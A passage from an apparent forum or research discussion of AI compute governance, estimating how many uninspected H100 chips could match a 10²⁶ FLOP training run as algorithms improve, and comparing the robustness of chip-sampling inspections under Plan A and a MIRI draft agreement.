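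Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov's example was Fable 5.0, which might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If newer methods make training three times as efficient, matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large model will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

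The risk from chips that inspectors miss depends on how large a training run must be to pose serious danger. Suppose the world has 30 million H100-equivalents and inspectors locate 99.9% of them, which would be a remarkable achievement. The missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months at 35% utilisation. If serious danger begins at that level, backslashN is right to worry. If it begins at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need more than four and a half years, giving inspectors much longer to find them.

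Better algorithms would shorten that time. This table gives the number of hidden H100s that could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a one-year run, if the compute required falls by a factor of three or six each year:

| Start of the run | Threefold progress | Sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| In two years | 1,000 | 250 |
| In four years | 110 | 7 |

The disclosure changes estimates of the starting point more clearly than estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. If planners overestimated Anthropic's compute as much as Nesov did for several Opus 4 models, they were off by a factor of at least three. A factor of three equals a year of algorithmic progress at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Losing that much time would weaken an agreement meant to last ten years but would not make it fail. If algorithms are also improving faster than the planners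 assumed, the agreement loses more time every year.

Chip sampling could still work if the starting point were lowered from runs of 10²⁶ FLOP to runs of 10²⁵. It would take ten times as many inspections, but that is only about 270 for a fleet of a million chips. The harder problem is finding chips that aren't in the directory, which sampling from the directory can't do.

The MIRI draft is less vulnerable than Plan A to smaller runs becoming more powerful, because its ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and it restricts the research that would improve those runs. But it would depend heavily on those restrictions. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year despite them, a one-year run on the 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it started about three and a half years from now. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that starting point would be almost six years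 away.
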